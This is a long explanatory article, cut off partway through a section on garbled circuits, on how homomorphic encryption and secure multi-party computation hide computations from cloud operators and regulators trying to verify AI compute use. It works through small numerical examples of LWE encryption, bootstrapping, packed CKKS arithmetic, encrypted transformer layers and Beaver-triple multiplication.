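# Homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation as obstacles to verifying what a computation does

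## What does an overseer need to see, and what does encryption hide?

Cryptographers developed fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) and secure multi-party computation (MPC) to keep data private during computation. With FHE, a machine calculates on data that its operator cannot read. With MPC, several operators calculate a joint result without seeing one another's data. Viand (2023), in the ETH Zurich doctoral thesis *Useable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, lists genome analysis, phishing email detection and the password monitor in Microsoft's Edge browser among the applications of FHE.

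The same property makes it harder to check what a computer is doing. A government that sets rules for training very large AI models needs a way to find out which machines are training one, and a treaty between rival states would need this even more. An inspector who finds only encrypted data on a machine learns much less than they would from unencrypted data. How much less depends on what the encryption covers, who holds the key, and what the inspector wants to know.

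### Operator, customer and overseer

The operator, usually a cloud company, runs the machines that perform the computation. The customer orders the computation and, when it is encrypted, holds the secret key. The overseer has to establish whether the computation obeys a rule, and may be a regulator, a treaty inspector, an auditor or a safety team inside an AI company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of controls built into chips, describes this work as confirming claims about how computing power is used, without necessarily having direct access to a model's proprietary details.

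Overseers are seldom present where a computation runs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments work through the cloud operator, much as they work through banks to catch money laundering. The operator already knows who is paying and which hardware they use. It could keep records, verify some facts about a job, and cut off a customer who breaks the rules.

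The roles do not always fall to separate firms. Several leading AI companies run their own data centres, so the regulator has no independent operator to ask in those cases. The customer's side can also involve more than one party. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it and the user who enters the queries. Any of them might hold the key to an encrypted job.

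### Why ordinary encryption stops at the processor

Plaintext is readable data, and ciphertext is the same data after encryption. A key is the information that controls the conversion. Many schemes use a pair of keys, a public one that anyone can use to encrypt data and a secret one that is required to decrypt it.

Data can be stored on a disk, in transit over a network, or in use inside a processor. Viand notes that encrypting stored data and data in transit is now nearly universal in industry, but a service provider generally still has to decrypt the data before processing it, and so has to keep the keys. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for protected AI computing in the cloud, treats data in use as the remaining gap in protection, exposed to privileged insiders and malicious administrators.

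Ordinary ciphertext is useless for calculation. Adding two ordinary ciphertexts produces gibberish, and a cloud without the key can do little with encrypted files except send them back, as Gentry points out in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos (1978) described the same problem three decades earlier in *On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms*. Their example was a small loan company that stores its records on a time-sharing computer, a forerunner of the cloud, and does not trust the systems programmers there. The company can easily store encrypted records, but the computer would need the plaintext to work out the average size of an outstanding loan.

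They saw four possible solutions. The company could buy its own computer. It could fetch the encrypted records and do the arithmetic at its own office, which would require a lot of communication. It could persuade the time-sharing firm to build hardware in which decrypted data exist only briefly, inside the processor, where nobody can access them. Or it could find an encryption method that permits arithmetic on the ciphertext. The hardware option resembles the protected chips that cloud companies now offer, and the last option became FHE.

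The gap was useful to overseers. Operators today do not normally inspect or retain their customers' code and data, according to Heim and colleagues, but this is a matter of policy and system design, and a court order can overrule it where the operator holds the keys. An operator that handles only ciphertext cannot hand over readable data even under a court order. Companies that sell encrypted computing present this as an advantage. In *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, an announcement by the Belgian company Belfort, De Poorter (2026) argues that a provider's promise not to use customer data offers no protection against an acquisition, a change in terms or a breach.

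### What a ciphertext gives away

The usual standard for encryption, semantic security, goes back to Goldwasser and Micali's *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (1982). They required that an adversary who knows the encryption method and has the ciphertext learn nothing about the plaintext.

Gentry defines semantic security as a game. An adversary chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and has to guess which one it is. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the adversary's success rate can be written as 1/2 + ε. The scheme is semantically secure if ε is negligible for every efficient adversary, meaning that as the security parameter λ (which sets the key length) grows, ε falls below 1/λᵏ for any constant k. The guarantee applies only to attacks that are computationally feasible, and it assumes that some mathematical problem is hard. It does not cover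 a message's length or when it is sent.

A scheme of this kind has to use randomness, so that one message has many possible ciphertexts. Otherwise the adversary could encrypt the first message with the public key and see whether the result matched. Because of this randomness, a regulator who suspects that a customer is processing a particular forbidden document cannot encrypt a copy and search the operator's disks for a match. Gentry gives the example of a cloud that sends a customer three encrypted files in answer to a search but cannot tell that they have the same content as three files it already stores.

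Even a small leak can undo the protection. Rivest and colleagues showed that an operator that can encrypt numbers of its choice and see which of two encrypted numbers is smaller can find any hidden number by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Twenty comparisons are enough to find a loan amount of up to a million dollars, in whole dollars. They concluded that the permitted operations could not, in general, include comparisons. FHE avoids this problem by keeping the result of each comparison encrypted, so the operator carries out the comparison without learning the result.

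### Three ways to protect data in use

FHE lets an operator add and multiply ciphertexts so that the result, once the customer decrypts it, equals the result of the same calculation on the plaintext. The operator can do this without the secret key and without contacting the customer during the calculation.

In secure multi-party computation (MPC), several parties exchange messages to compute a function of all their inputs while keeping each input private. The standard example comes from Yao's *Protocols for Secure Computations*, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing anything else about their wealth to each other.

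A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area of a chip that hides data from the operator and can report which code it runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that cloud customers mostly use TEEs to hide their jobs from the cloud provider.

Data inside a TEE exist as plaintext, and their protection depends on the chip and its maker, whereas with FHE the machine never has the plaintext. The TEE's reporting function could also help an overseer, because a developer could use it to prove selected facts about a job to a regulator without revealing the model or its training data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says this still needs research before it is good enough for governance on AI chips.

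Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos proposed computing on encrypted data in 1978, though Rivest admitted, in a discussion printed with the paper, that he found none of their sample schemes very satisfactory. Yao posed the general problem of joint computation in 1982. *Secure Computation* (Micali and Rogaway, 1991) traces its field to that paper, another by Yao in 1986, and work by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson in 1987. Gentry presented the first feasible fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) scheme in 2009. A first implementation followed a year later, and schemes of that generation needed about half an hour for a single multiplication.

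### Eight rented accelerators

Suppose a company rents eight AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, from a cloud operator. It uses them to run a language model that answers questions about the company's documents. Staff encrypt each document with FHE at the company's office and keep the secret key there, so the rented machines handle the text only as ciphertext. A regulator then asks the cloud operator what the job is.

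Something close to this exists. On 30 November 2026 Belfort released Bel-0, a research preview that runs Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, on encrypted prompts. It runs on eight Nvidia B200 chips, and De Poorter gives its speed as two tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, according to 4Nieuws' *Belfort AI* (2026). *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, a tutorial by Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), judged existing systems of this kind to be far from practical deployment.

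Bel-0 also shows why an overseer should first ask who holds the key. Belfort describes a service in which only the user can decrypt. But according to 4Nieuws, relaying a WIRED report, the public demo uses one shared key that Belfort keeps on its own server, so the company could in principle decrypt the conversations. The calculation on the eight chips can be identical in both arrangements. A regulator could demand the demo's plaintext from Belfort, but would have to get it from the user in the service Belfort describes.

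### Input, program, output, and the job itself

In the example, FHE hides the input from the operator, as it always does, but it does not always hide the program. The company might run a published model whose code and weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) sit on the rented machines in plaintext. The operator can then see that the job is a language model, and which one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists reading the code on the chips as one way to confirm that nobody is using them for a large training run. This method needs little new technology but a great deal of access, and it would still work on this job.

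It would fail if the company encrypted the program too. Gentry notes that a customer can send an encrypted description of a function, so that the cloud operator does not know what it is searching for. The operator then runs a general-purpose procedure that takes the description as one more ciphertext. Hiding the program from the customer is a separate problem, which arises when a provider wants to keep its model secret from users. FHE does not do this by default, as Viand explains, and a customer might learn something about the program from the result. FHE also does not prove that the operator ran the requested program, or any program.

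The output leaves the machine as ciphertext. Its size need not reveal much either, because the customer has to fix it in advance. A customer who asks for all files containing certain words must also say how much data to return, such as one megabyte, and the computation cuts the answer or pads it with zeros to fit.

Encryption does not hide the fact that a computation is taking place. The cloud operator knows from billing data how many accelerators a customer has rented and for how long, and can measure the electricity they draw and the traffic between machines. Heim and colleagues consider the billing data very hard or impossible for a customer to falsify. They are less confident about power and network measurements, because a customer could change how a job runs to make those measurements misleading, though this would probably reduce the job's performance.

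### How large, what it contains, what it is for

Existing rules mostly concern the size of a computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations on numbers). In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ before the government revoked it. Size is also the easiest property for an operator to estimate without reading anything, using the number of chips and the hours they ran. Encryption distorts the estimate, because an encrypted job takes many more machine operations than the same job on plaintext.

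The job on the eight accelerators would fall outside these thresholds because it is inference, the running of a finished model, and Ansari finds that the threshold rules don't cover inference. He considers this a serious omission, since a developer can make up for less training with more computation at the time of use. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another that samples many answers or reasons at greater length. Regulators who accept this argument will want to look at individual queries, which would affect users' privacy far more directly than counting the operations in a training run and give them a good reason to want encryption.

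Other rules concern what a computation contains. The same executive order set a special reporting requirement for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and an inspector cannot tell from a job's size or electricity use whether its dataset contains genomes or novels. In 2024 Heim and colleagues judged that operators could probably use data they already collect to distinguish large training jobs from inference. They did not think operators could verify the data or code in a job without looking at it, and FHE prevents operators from looking at the data.

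Purpose is the hardest thing to establish. It includes both the type of job, such as training, inference or something unrelated to AI, and how somebody uses the results. Outside signals carry some information about the type of job. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists as unsolved the question of whether operators can tell from high-level data that an inference job involves malicious cyberactivity, and this problem is open even for unencrypted jobs. The same language model can occupy eight chips for the same number of hours whether it is summarising contracts or drafting an attack on a hospital's network. An overseer with the legal power to read plaintext prompts could tell which it was in minutes. If the prompts are encrypted, the cloud operator can give the regulator only the customer's name, a bill and perhaps the name of the model, and the regulator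 has to ask the company that holds the key for anything more.

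## How can a computer calculate on data it cannot read?

The eight rented accelerators run every layer of a language model on documents that the cloud operator cannot read. This works because an FHE ciphertext is a list of numbers with a simple arithmetical relation to the message, so arithmetic on ciphertexts also performs arithmetic on the messages inside them. All modern schemes rest on variants of one problem, learning with errors (LWE), as Ali, Choi and colleagues (2025) note in *HEIR*. The errors are small random numbers that hide the message. They grow as the computation proceeds, and much of the difficulty of FHE is keeping them small.

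### Learning with errors: a worked sum

All the arithmetic takes place modulo a number q, which means that results wrap around like the hours on a clock. If q is 1024, then 1030 becomes 6. The secret key s is a list of numbers. To encrypt a message m, the customer picks a fresh random list a of the same length and a small random error e, and computes

b = a·s + Δm + e (mod q)

The term a·s means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The scaling factor Δ is a fixed number that makes the message much larger than the error. The ciphertext is the pair (a, b). *TFHE Deep Dive*, a tutorial by the FHE software company Zama, calls a the mask and b the body.

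In a small example with q = 1024, Δ = 256 and s = (3, 5), the message can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. To encrypt the message 1, the customer draws a = (100, 200) and e = 2. Then a·s = 300 + 1000 = 1300, and adding 256 and 2 gives 1558, which wraps around to b = 534. To encrypt the message 2, the customer draws a = (50, 7) and e = −3. Then a·s = 150 + 35 = 185, and adding 512 and −3 gives b = 694.

The operator receives both ciphertexts and adds them entry by entry, which does not require the key. The new mask is (150, 207). The new body is 534 + 694 = 1228, which wraps around to 204.

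The customer decrypts the sum by subtracting a·s from b. Here a·s = 450 + 1035 = 1485, and 204 − 1485 = −1281, which wraps around to 767. Dividing by 256 gives 2.996, which rounds to 3, the sum of 1 and 2. The result before division would have been exactly 768 without the two errors, 2 and −3, which add up to −1. Rounding removes this combined error.

Rounding gives the right answer as long as the total error stays below Δ/2, which is 128 here. If the error is larger, the result rounds to a different message, and the customer gets a wrong number with no indication that it is wrong.

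The errors protect the key. Without them, anyone who knew the messages in two ciphertexts could solve two equations for the two unknown numbers in the key. With errors, the equations are only roughly true, and for long keys nobody knows an efficient way to solve them. The toy key is short enough to find in about a million guesses. *Measuring Computational Universality of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), which compares schemes, gives realistic sizes of between about 1,000 and 33,000 coefficients in place of the two key numbers, and a modulus several hundred bits long.

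Those coefficients belong to polynomials. Most practical schemes use Ring-LWE, in which the key, the mask, the message and the error are all polynomials, but the formula for b is the same. Zama's tutorial uses an example with four coefficients, where X⁴ is replaced by −1 so that products never have more than four coefficients. The polynomial form saves a lot of space. With plain LWE and a key of 1,000 numbers, one message needs a ciphertext of 1,001 numbers. A Ring-LWE ciphertext consists of two polynomials and can carry as many messages as one polynomial has coefficients.

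### Why multiplication is harder than addition

Multiplying a ciphertext by a number the operator knows is still fairly easy. Tripling the first ciphertext above gives the mask (300, 600) and the body 578, which decrypts to 774, or 3 × 256 plus an error of 6, three times the original error. *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Ko, 2025) derives the general rule that the error grows by the same factor as the message. A neural network whose weights the operator holds in plaintext uses this operation all the time.

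When both factors are encrypted, their errors multiply each other. This is easiest to see in a simpler scheme that Gentry describes, which uses whole numbers instead of LWE. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit, the customer takes a small random number that is even for 0 and odd for 1, and adds a random multiple of p. To decrypt, the customer finds the distance from the encrypted number to the nearest multiple of p and checks whether that distance is odd or even.

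Let p = 1001. One encryption of 1 is 5 + 7 × 1001 = 7012, and another is 7 + 4 × 1001 = 4011. If the operator multiplies them, the product lies 35 above a multiple of 1001, because 5 × 7 = 35. Since 35 is odd, the product correctly decrypts to 1. If the operator then squares the product, a second multiplication in a row, the distance becomes 35 × 35 = 1225. This exceeds 1001, so it wraps around to 224, which is even, and the customer reads 0 instead of 1. Adding seventy fresh ciphertexts with a distance of 7 each would give a distance of only 490, which is too small to wrap around.

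In Gentry's scheme, multiplying a ciphertext with a k-bit error by one with a j-bit error gives an error of about k + j bits, so each squaring roughly doubles the length of the error. LWE schemes follow a similar pattern. *Quantum Blind Rotation for Fast Functional Bootstrapping* (2024) describes their error growth as linear under addition and exponential under multiplication.

Designers of encrypted programs therefore track multiplicative depth, the number of multiplications in the longest chain where each result feeds into the next. A sum of a thousand independent products has a depth of one. Computing x⁸ by multiplying by x seven times has a depth of seven, while squaring three times gives the same answer with a depth of three.

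Multiplication also makes LWE ciphertexts longer. Decryption subtracts a·s, so the product of two ciphertexts has a term for each product of two key entries. With a key of n numbers, the ciphertext grows from n + 1 numbers to n² + n + 1. In the toy example, it grows from three numbers to seven. With a key of 1,000 numbers, it grows to about a million, and the next multiplication would make it much longer still.

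Relinearisation shrinks the ciphertext back to its normal length. The customer encrypts the products of key entries and gives the resulting ciphertexts to the operator, who uses them to replace the quadratic terms with linear ones. This step adds some error. According to *A Tutorial Introduction to Lattice-based Cryptography and Homomorphic Encryption* (2022), one common version also needs an extra security assumption, because the customer publishes information about a key, encrypted under that same key.

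The relinearisation material is one kind of evaluation key. An operator usually needs several such keys, and can use them to calculate on encrypted data but not to decrypt it.

### Bootstrapping

For a short program, the customer can choose a modulus large enough to absorb all the error, which is called levelled encryption. Each multiplication uses up one level, and the program must finish before the levels run out. Viand notes that most programs in BGV and BFV, two schemes for whole numbers, need only levelled encryption. A language model requires too many successive multiplications for this, so its ciphertexts need refreshing along the way.

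Decryption removes the error because it ends with rounding, but the operator must not decrypt the data. Gentry's solution was to have the operator run the decryption procedure under encryption. This is possible because decryption can be written as a circuit, a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications, and FHE can run circuits on encrypted inputs.

The customer first encrypts the secret key and gives the result to the operator as part of the evaluation keys. When a ciphertext has accumulated too much error, the operator feeds it into the decryption circuit together with the encrypted key. The circuit would output the message itself if the key were readable, but because the key is encrypted, it outputs an encryption of the message. The rounding in decryption removes the old error, so the new ciphertext contains only the error from running the circuit, which doesn't depend on how long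 the computation has already lasted.

Gentry compares this to a jeweller whose workers assemble rings inside locked gloveboxes, using gloves that stiffen after a minute. The jeweller gives each worker a second box with the key to the first locked inside it. When the first pair of gloves stiffens, the worker puts the first box into the second, unlocks it there and continues assembling the ring. This fails if unlocking takes the whole minute. Similarly, a scheme can only be bootstrapped if it can run its own decryption circuit and then perform at least one more operation.

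The whole-number scheme above narrowly fails this test because its decryption involves multiplying two very long numbers. Gentry and his co-authors fixed this by publishing a hint about the key. Whoever handles a ciphertext uses the hint to do part of the decryption in advance, leaving a short sum that the scheme can compute. The hint does not reveal the key as long as an additional mathematical problem is hard to solve.

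The customer can supply a chain of keys, each encrypted under the next, or a single key encrypted under itself. A single key is more convenient because nobody has to decide in advance how deep the computation will go. Gentry knew of no attack on his scheme that exploited a key encrypted under itself, but he found the practice hard to prove safe. In either case, the operator's disks hold the customer's secret key in encrypted form, and a regulator who seized them could not decrypt it.

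Bootstrapping in TFHE, a scheme for bits and small integers, is unusual because it also does useful computation. *D-1.8 Noise Bootstrapping*, a chapter from the online edition of Ko's textbook, explains the method with a lookup table stored in a polynomial's coefficients. Each possible message fills a block of neighbouring positions in the table, and in the chapter's example the message 1 fills positions 4 to 7. A ciphertext of 1 with no error would point to position 4, and one with a small error might point to position 5, but both positions hold the value 1 with no error.

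The operator has to rotate the table until the right entry is at the front, without knowing how far to turn it. For each bit of the secret key, the operator computes a rotated and an unrotated version of the table and uses the encrypted key bit to select one of them. After the last bit, the front entry is a fresh encryption of the message. The table can instead hold a function of each message, such as its square, or a 1 for every message above some limit. The same steps then produce a fresh encryption of the function's result. Zama's *Security and cryptography* documentation calls this programmable bootstrapping and lists the two evaluation keys it requires: a bootstrapping key, and a key-switching key that brings the result back under the original key.

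### Integers, approximate numbers and bits

The main schemes differ in what a ciphertext holds and in which operations are cheap.

| Scheme | What one ciphertext holds | Good at | Poor at |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGV and BFV | Thousands of whole numbers | Exact addition and multiplication | Comparisons; bootstrapping is so slow that most implementations omit it |
| CKKS | Thousands of real numbers, approximately | Large amounts of arithmetic, as in neural networks | Exact answers; comparisons of nearly equal numbers |
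| TFHE | One bit or small integer | Comparisons, logic and lookup tables, with fast bootstrapping | Arithmetic on larger numbers |

CKKS, which most encrypted language models use, stores a real number as a whole number multiplied by a scale. With a scale of 1,000, the numbers 1.5 and 2.25 become 1500 and 2250. Their product is 3,375,000, which has a scale of a million, so the operator divides by 1,000 in a step called rescaling and gets 3375, which represents 3.375. Encryption adds small errors to the last digits. If they turn the inputs into 1501 and 2249, the answer comes out as 3.376. Viand points out that CKKS is not strictly an FHE scheme, since decryption returns only an approximate result. Its accuracy declines gradually, whereas BFV keeps the message intact until the error crosses a threshold and the message is lost.

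A neural network can usually tolerate an error in the third decimal place, but not every program can. To test which of two numbers is larger, a program needs the sign of their difference, which jumps at zero. CKKS can compute only polynomials, which have no jumps, so the answer is always unreliable when the two numbers are nearly equal. *Measuring Computational Universality of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* describes this as unacceptable in fields such as finance and genomics. TFHE compares numbers exactly, but the same paper reports that it takes about 30 seconds to multiply two 16-bit integers. Some systems convert ciphertexts from one scheme to another partway through, but the conversion also takes a lot of computation.

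### Thousands of numbers in one ciphertext

In BGV, BFV and CKKS, one ciphertext can hold a long list of numbers, each in its own slot. This is called packing. Ali and colleagues give typical list lengths of between 1,024 and 131,072. Packing works because a polynomial with N coefficients is determined by its values at N suitable points, and adding or multiplying two polynomials adds or multiplies their values at each point. If the customer uses the listed numbers as these values, a single operation on the ciphertext processes the whole list.

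The operator can add two packed lists, multiply them slot by slot, and rotate a list, which shifts every number by the same number of places. It cannot directly pick out one slot and combine it with another.

Even adding up a list therefore takes planning. Suppose a ciphertext holds (1, 2, 3, 4). The operator rotates a copy by two places to get (3, 4, 1, 2) and adds it to the original, which gives (4, 6, 4, 6). Rotating a copy of that by one place and adding again gives (10, 10, 10, 10), so every slot holds the total. A list of eight numbers takes three rotations, and a list of 32,768 takes fifteen. Each rotation requires an evaluation key and is among the slower operations, so arranging the data well can make a program many times faster.

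Some systems fill a ciphertext's slots with queries from several users to reduce the computation per query. Lim and colleagues note that this requires the users to share a key, unless one user submits many queries at once. If users share a key, an overseer looking for the ciphertext's key holder may find a group of people instead of one.

### What a transformer layer needs

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same structure. In existing encrypted systems, the user's device generally performs the first step, splitting the text into tokens and turning each into a list of numbers. The device then encrypts the resulting matrix, which has one row per token, and sends it to the operator.

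Each layer begins with attention, which lets the model relate tokens to each other. The operator multiplies the encrypted matrix by three sets of weights to get matrices called Q, K and V, and then computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns exchanged, and d is the length of a row of K. The weights may be in plaintext, which makes the first three products comparatively cheap. Q and K both depend on the user's text, so multiplying them means multiplying ciphertexts by ciphertexts.

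The operator must compute all these products using slot-by-slot multiplication, addition and rotation. One method that Lim and colleagues describe stores a matrix as a list of its entries, read along the diagonals. Each entry in the list is one step down and one step right from the previous one, wrapping around at the edges, so a matrix with the rows (1, 2, 3, 4), (5, 6, 7, 8) and (9, 10, 11, 12) becomes 1, 6, 11, 4, 5, 10, 3, 8, 9, 2, 7, 12. When both matrices are in this form, the operator can compute their product from rotated copies with a multiplicative depth of one.

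Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. CKKS has neither exponentials nor division, so programmers approximate both with polynomials. One substitute for eˣ is (1 + x/128)¹²⁸, which takes seven squarings. For x = 1 it gives 2.708, while the true value is 2.718. For division, a program can start with a rough guess y for 1/a and repeatedly replace it with y(2 − ay). If a is 4 and the first guess is 0.2, the next values are 0.24 and 0.2496, quickly approaching 0.25. Every round uses up more levels, so the program needs bootstrapping sooner.

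These substitutes are accurate only within a limited range of inputs. Large scores make the exponentials enormous, and very negative scores make them too small to distinguish from the encryption error. A plaintext program avoids the first problem by subtracting the largest score from every score. Encrypted programs subtract an estimate of the largest score, or a constant, because finding the true maximum takes many comparisons.

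The next step after attention is layer normalisation, which subtracts each row's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Computing the mean requires rotations, and the division requires another polynomial. The result goes through a feed-forward network, which consists of two more matrix products with a curved function called GELU between them. GELU also needs a polynomial. A second normalisation follows the network.

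Developers can imitate the original functions closely, so that an existing model's weights still work, or replace them with simpler functions and retrain the model. The second option makes the encrypted model faster, but developers can't use a published model as it is. Lim and colleagues report that the polynomial versions lose very little accuracy in the systems built so far, which were mostly tested on BERT-Base, a small model from 2018.

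Generating text with a model requires choosing a token, adding it to the input and running the model again. The operator can choose the token under encryption, and Lim and colleagues describe several recent methods for doing so. In 2026, they considered it an open problem to combine such a method with encrypted storage of earlier attention results so that the operator could generate a whole text without the user's help.

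### Why an encrypted program cannot branch

An ordinary program tests a value and runs one set of instructions or another depending on the result. Under FHE the result stays encrypted, so the operator cannot tell which set to run and has to compute both and combine their outputs.

Suppose a bank charges a fee of 30 if an account is overdrawn and 5 if it is not. The operator computes an encrypted bit c, which is 1 if the account is overdrawn and 0 otherwise, and then calculates 30c + 5(1 − c), which multiplies the unwanted fee by zero. Computing both branches takes little work when each is a single number, but each may be a long calculation, and ten nested tests can lead to 1,024 paths.

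Loops cause a similar problem. If a program repeated a step until it found an answer, the operator could tell when it had found one because the program would stop. The programmer therefore has to set a maximum number of repetitions, and the operator always runs all of them.

Searching also becomes slower. To find an entry in a sorted list of a million, an ordinary computer looks at about twenty entries, halving the range each time. An operator working on ciphertexts has to process every entry. Gentry explains that if the operator skipped half of them, it would learn that those entries were irrelevant, which the encryption is supposed to hide. A customer can give up some privacy for speed by telling the operator which 1% of the files contains the answer. This cuts the work by a factor of a hundred.

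*SoK* (Guan et al., 2026), a survey of more than 125 works, concludes that programs on encrypted data form a separate paradigm of computation for this reason. This also removes a source of evidence for an overseer, because the instructions, their order and the running time depend on the program and the size of its inputs, not on what they contain. The accelerators perform the same operations on any two prompts padded to the same length.

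A language model running on unencrypted data stops generating text when it produces a special end token. Under FHE, the operator cannot see that token, so they must either generate a fixed number of tokens or wait for the user to send a stop signal, which reveals roughly how long the answer was.

### Compilers

Writing such programs by hand takes rare expertise. In August 2025, Ali and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, every publicly described FHE system in production used hand-optimised routines, had needed a team of cryptography experts, and ran comparatively simple circuits. Their open-source compiler, HEIR, developed at Google with outside partners, translates an ordinary program into one that works on ciphertexts.

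The programmer marks which inputs are secret. In one example, a short Python function takes two secret lists of 1,024 numbers, adds the second list to the first list ten times, and squares the result. Apart from the secrecy labels and one line that calls the compiler, the function is normal Python.

HEIR first traces which values depend on the secret inputs, so that everything else can stay in plaintext. It rewrites "if" statements as selections between two computed results and gives loops a fixed length, using limits supplied by the programmer. For a scheme such as CKKS, it then arranges the data in slots, replaces functions such as exponentials with polynomials, and inserts the relinearisation, rescaling and bootstrapping steps. It also helps choose the size of the modulus and the polynomials, aiming for a standard level of security. It outputs code for one of several encryption libraries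 or for specialised hardware.

On 14 August 2026 Google presented HEIR as a tool for converting trained AI models. *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* (Kun, 2026) introduced four examples: a recommender system, a credit card fraud detector, a detector of unusual network traffic, and a model that listens for a spoken trigger word. The simplest is the fraud detector, which takes 82 numbers describing a transaction, fits them into a single ciphertext, and passes them through three small layers without bootstrapping. The customer decrypts two scores, "legitimate" and "fraud", and the operator sees neither.

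Google says it aims to build a one-click tool for non-experts, but in a companion article, *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, Kun (2026) calls the four models "small, but nontrivial" and says that preparing a model for HEIR is not yet automated. The fraud detector lost about two bits of precision when encrypted, and balancing precision against speed still takes expert knowledge. This manual work limits who can run an encrypted model today. If Google automates it, overseers can expect encrypted jobs from companies that employ no cryptographers.

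HEIR also has a debugging mode that lets a developer decrypt and inspect the intermediate values after each operation. The mode needs the secret key, so a customer could use it to show an overseer what happened at every step of a job, but the operator could not.

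## How can several parties compute together when none of them sees the data?

Under FHE, anyone who obtains the secret key, including an overseer, can read everything. The most common form of secure multi-party computation (MPC) has no such key. Several operators each hold a random-looking piece of every number, calculate on their pieces, and combine only the pieces of the result.

### Splitting a number into shares

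Suppose a hospital wants three operators, A, B and C, to calculate with the number 7 without learning it. All arithmetic is modulo 101. The hospital draws two random numbers between 0 and 100, say 58 and 90, and sends one to A and the other to B. C gets the number that brings the total to 7, which is 7 − 58 − 90 = −141, or 61 modulo 101. The three shares add up to 209, which is 7 modulo 101.

This is additive secret sharing. If A and B combine their shares, they still cannot tell what the secret is, because C's share could be any of 101 numbers and each would give a different secret. FHE ciphertexts are safe only while a mathematical problem stays hard to solve, but no amount of computing power would help A and B, because two of these three shares contain no information about the secret. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) call this information-theoretic security in *SoK: Demystifying the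 multiverse of MPC protocols*.

A second hospital shares the number 5 as 33, 14 and 59. To add the two secrets, each operator adds the two shares it holds, without exchanging messages with the others. A gets 91, B gets 104, which wraps around to 3, and C gets 120, which wraps around to 19. These new shares total 113, or 12 modulo 101. The operators can also multiply a secret by a public number without exchanging messages, since each multiplies its own share by that number.

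Additive sharing needs every share to recover the secret, but Shamir's scheme lets the hospital choose a smaller number. Lindell (2021) explains in *Secure Multiparty Computation* that the owner of the secret picks a random curve whose height at zero is the secret, and gives each party the height at another point. With the straight line 7 + 20x, the operators receive 27, 47 and 67. Any two of them can work out the line and its height at zero, 7. One operator alone can't determine the secret, because a line can be drawn through that operator's point and any possible secret. A curve of higher degree requires more operators to cooperate.

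### Multiplying two secrets

If each operator multiplies its share of 7 by its share of 5, the products add up to 6 instead of 35. The correct product also includes terms such as A's share of 7 times B's share of 5, and no operator holds both shares.

The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which *ORQ* (2025) credits to a 1991 paper by Beaver. Before the computation starts, the operators receive shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c. No operator knows a, b or c. For example, let a = 3, b = 10 and c = 30, and let the two secrets be x = 7 and y = 5.

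Each operator subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. The operators then publish these differences and add them up, which cryptographers call opening a value. Everyone learns that d = x − a = 4 and e = y − b = −5. Since x = a + d and y = b + e,

xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e = 30 + 4·10 + (−5)·3 + 4·(−5) = 35

The operators know d and e, so they can compute shares of the right-hand side without further messages. Each multiplies its share of b by 4 and its share of a by −5, and adds both products to its share of c. One operator, here A, also adds the −20.

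| Value | A's share | B's share | C's share | Total modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 58 | 90 | 61 | 7 |
| y | 33 | 14 | 59 | 5 |
| a | 20 | 45 | 39 | 3 |
| b | 71 | 8 | 32 | 10 |
| c | 40 | 66 | 25 | 30 |
| d, opened | 38 | 45 | 22 | 4 |
| e, opened | 63 | 6 | 27 | 96, which is −5 |
| xy | 2 | 75 | 59 | 35 |

Publishing d = 4 is safe because a is random and, for every possible x, exactly one a would have given 4. The operators must discard the triple after one use. If they hid another secret with the same a, the difference between the two published values would equal the difference between the two secrets.

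Anyone who knows a and sees d can work out x, so it matters who makes the triples. In *Privacy-preserving Logistic Regression with Secret Sharing* (2021), a trusted initialiser hands them out in advance. If such a dealer kept a record of the triples and saw the opened values, it could work out every number that went into a multiplication. Operators without a trusted dealer have to make the triples together, which *Prio* (2017) describes as the resource-intensive part of traditional MPC. They can do this before the inputs arrive, since triples do not depend on the data.

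Operators using Shamir's scheme can multiply without a triple if enough of them take part. Suppose the second hospital shares its 5 with the line 5 + 3x, giving the operators 8, 11 and 14. Each operator multiplies its two shares modulo 101, and the results are 14, 12 and 29. The products lie on a parabola whose height at zero is 35. Two points no longer determine the curve, so the operators run an extra step that puts the product back on a straight line before they continue.

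With addition and multiplication, the operators can evaluate any circuit, as under FHE. No error accumulates, so they do not need bootstrapping, but they have to communicate throughout. They can do many independent multiplications in one exchange of messages, but a multiplication that uses an earlier product has to wait for it, so a deep circuit needs many exchanges, one after another.

### Garbled circuits

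Two parties can also compute together using a method that goes back to Yao. They write the function as a circuit of logic gates such as AND and OR, whose wires each carry a 0 or a 1. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) calls the party who prepares the circuit the garbler and the one who runs it the evaluator.

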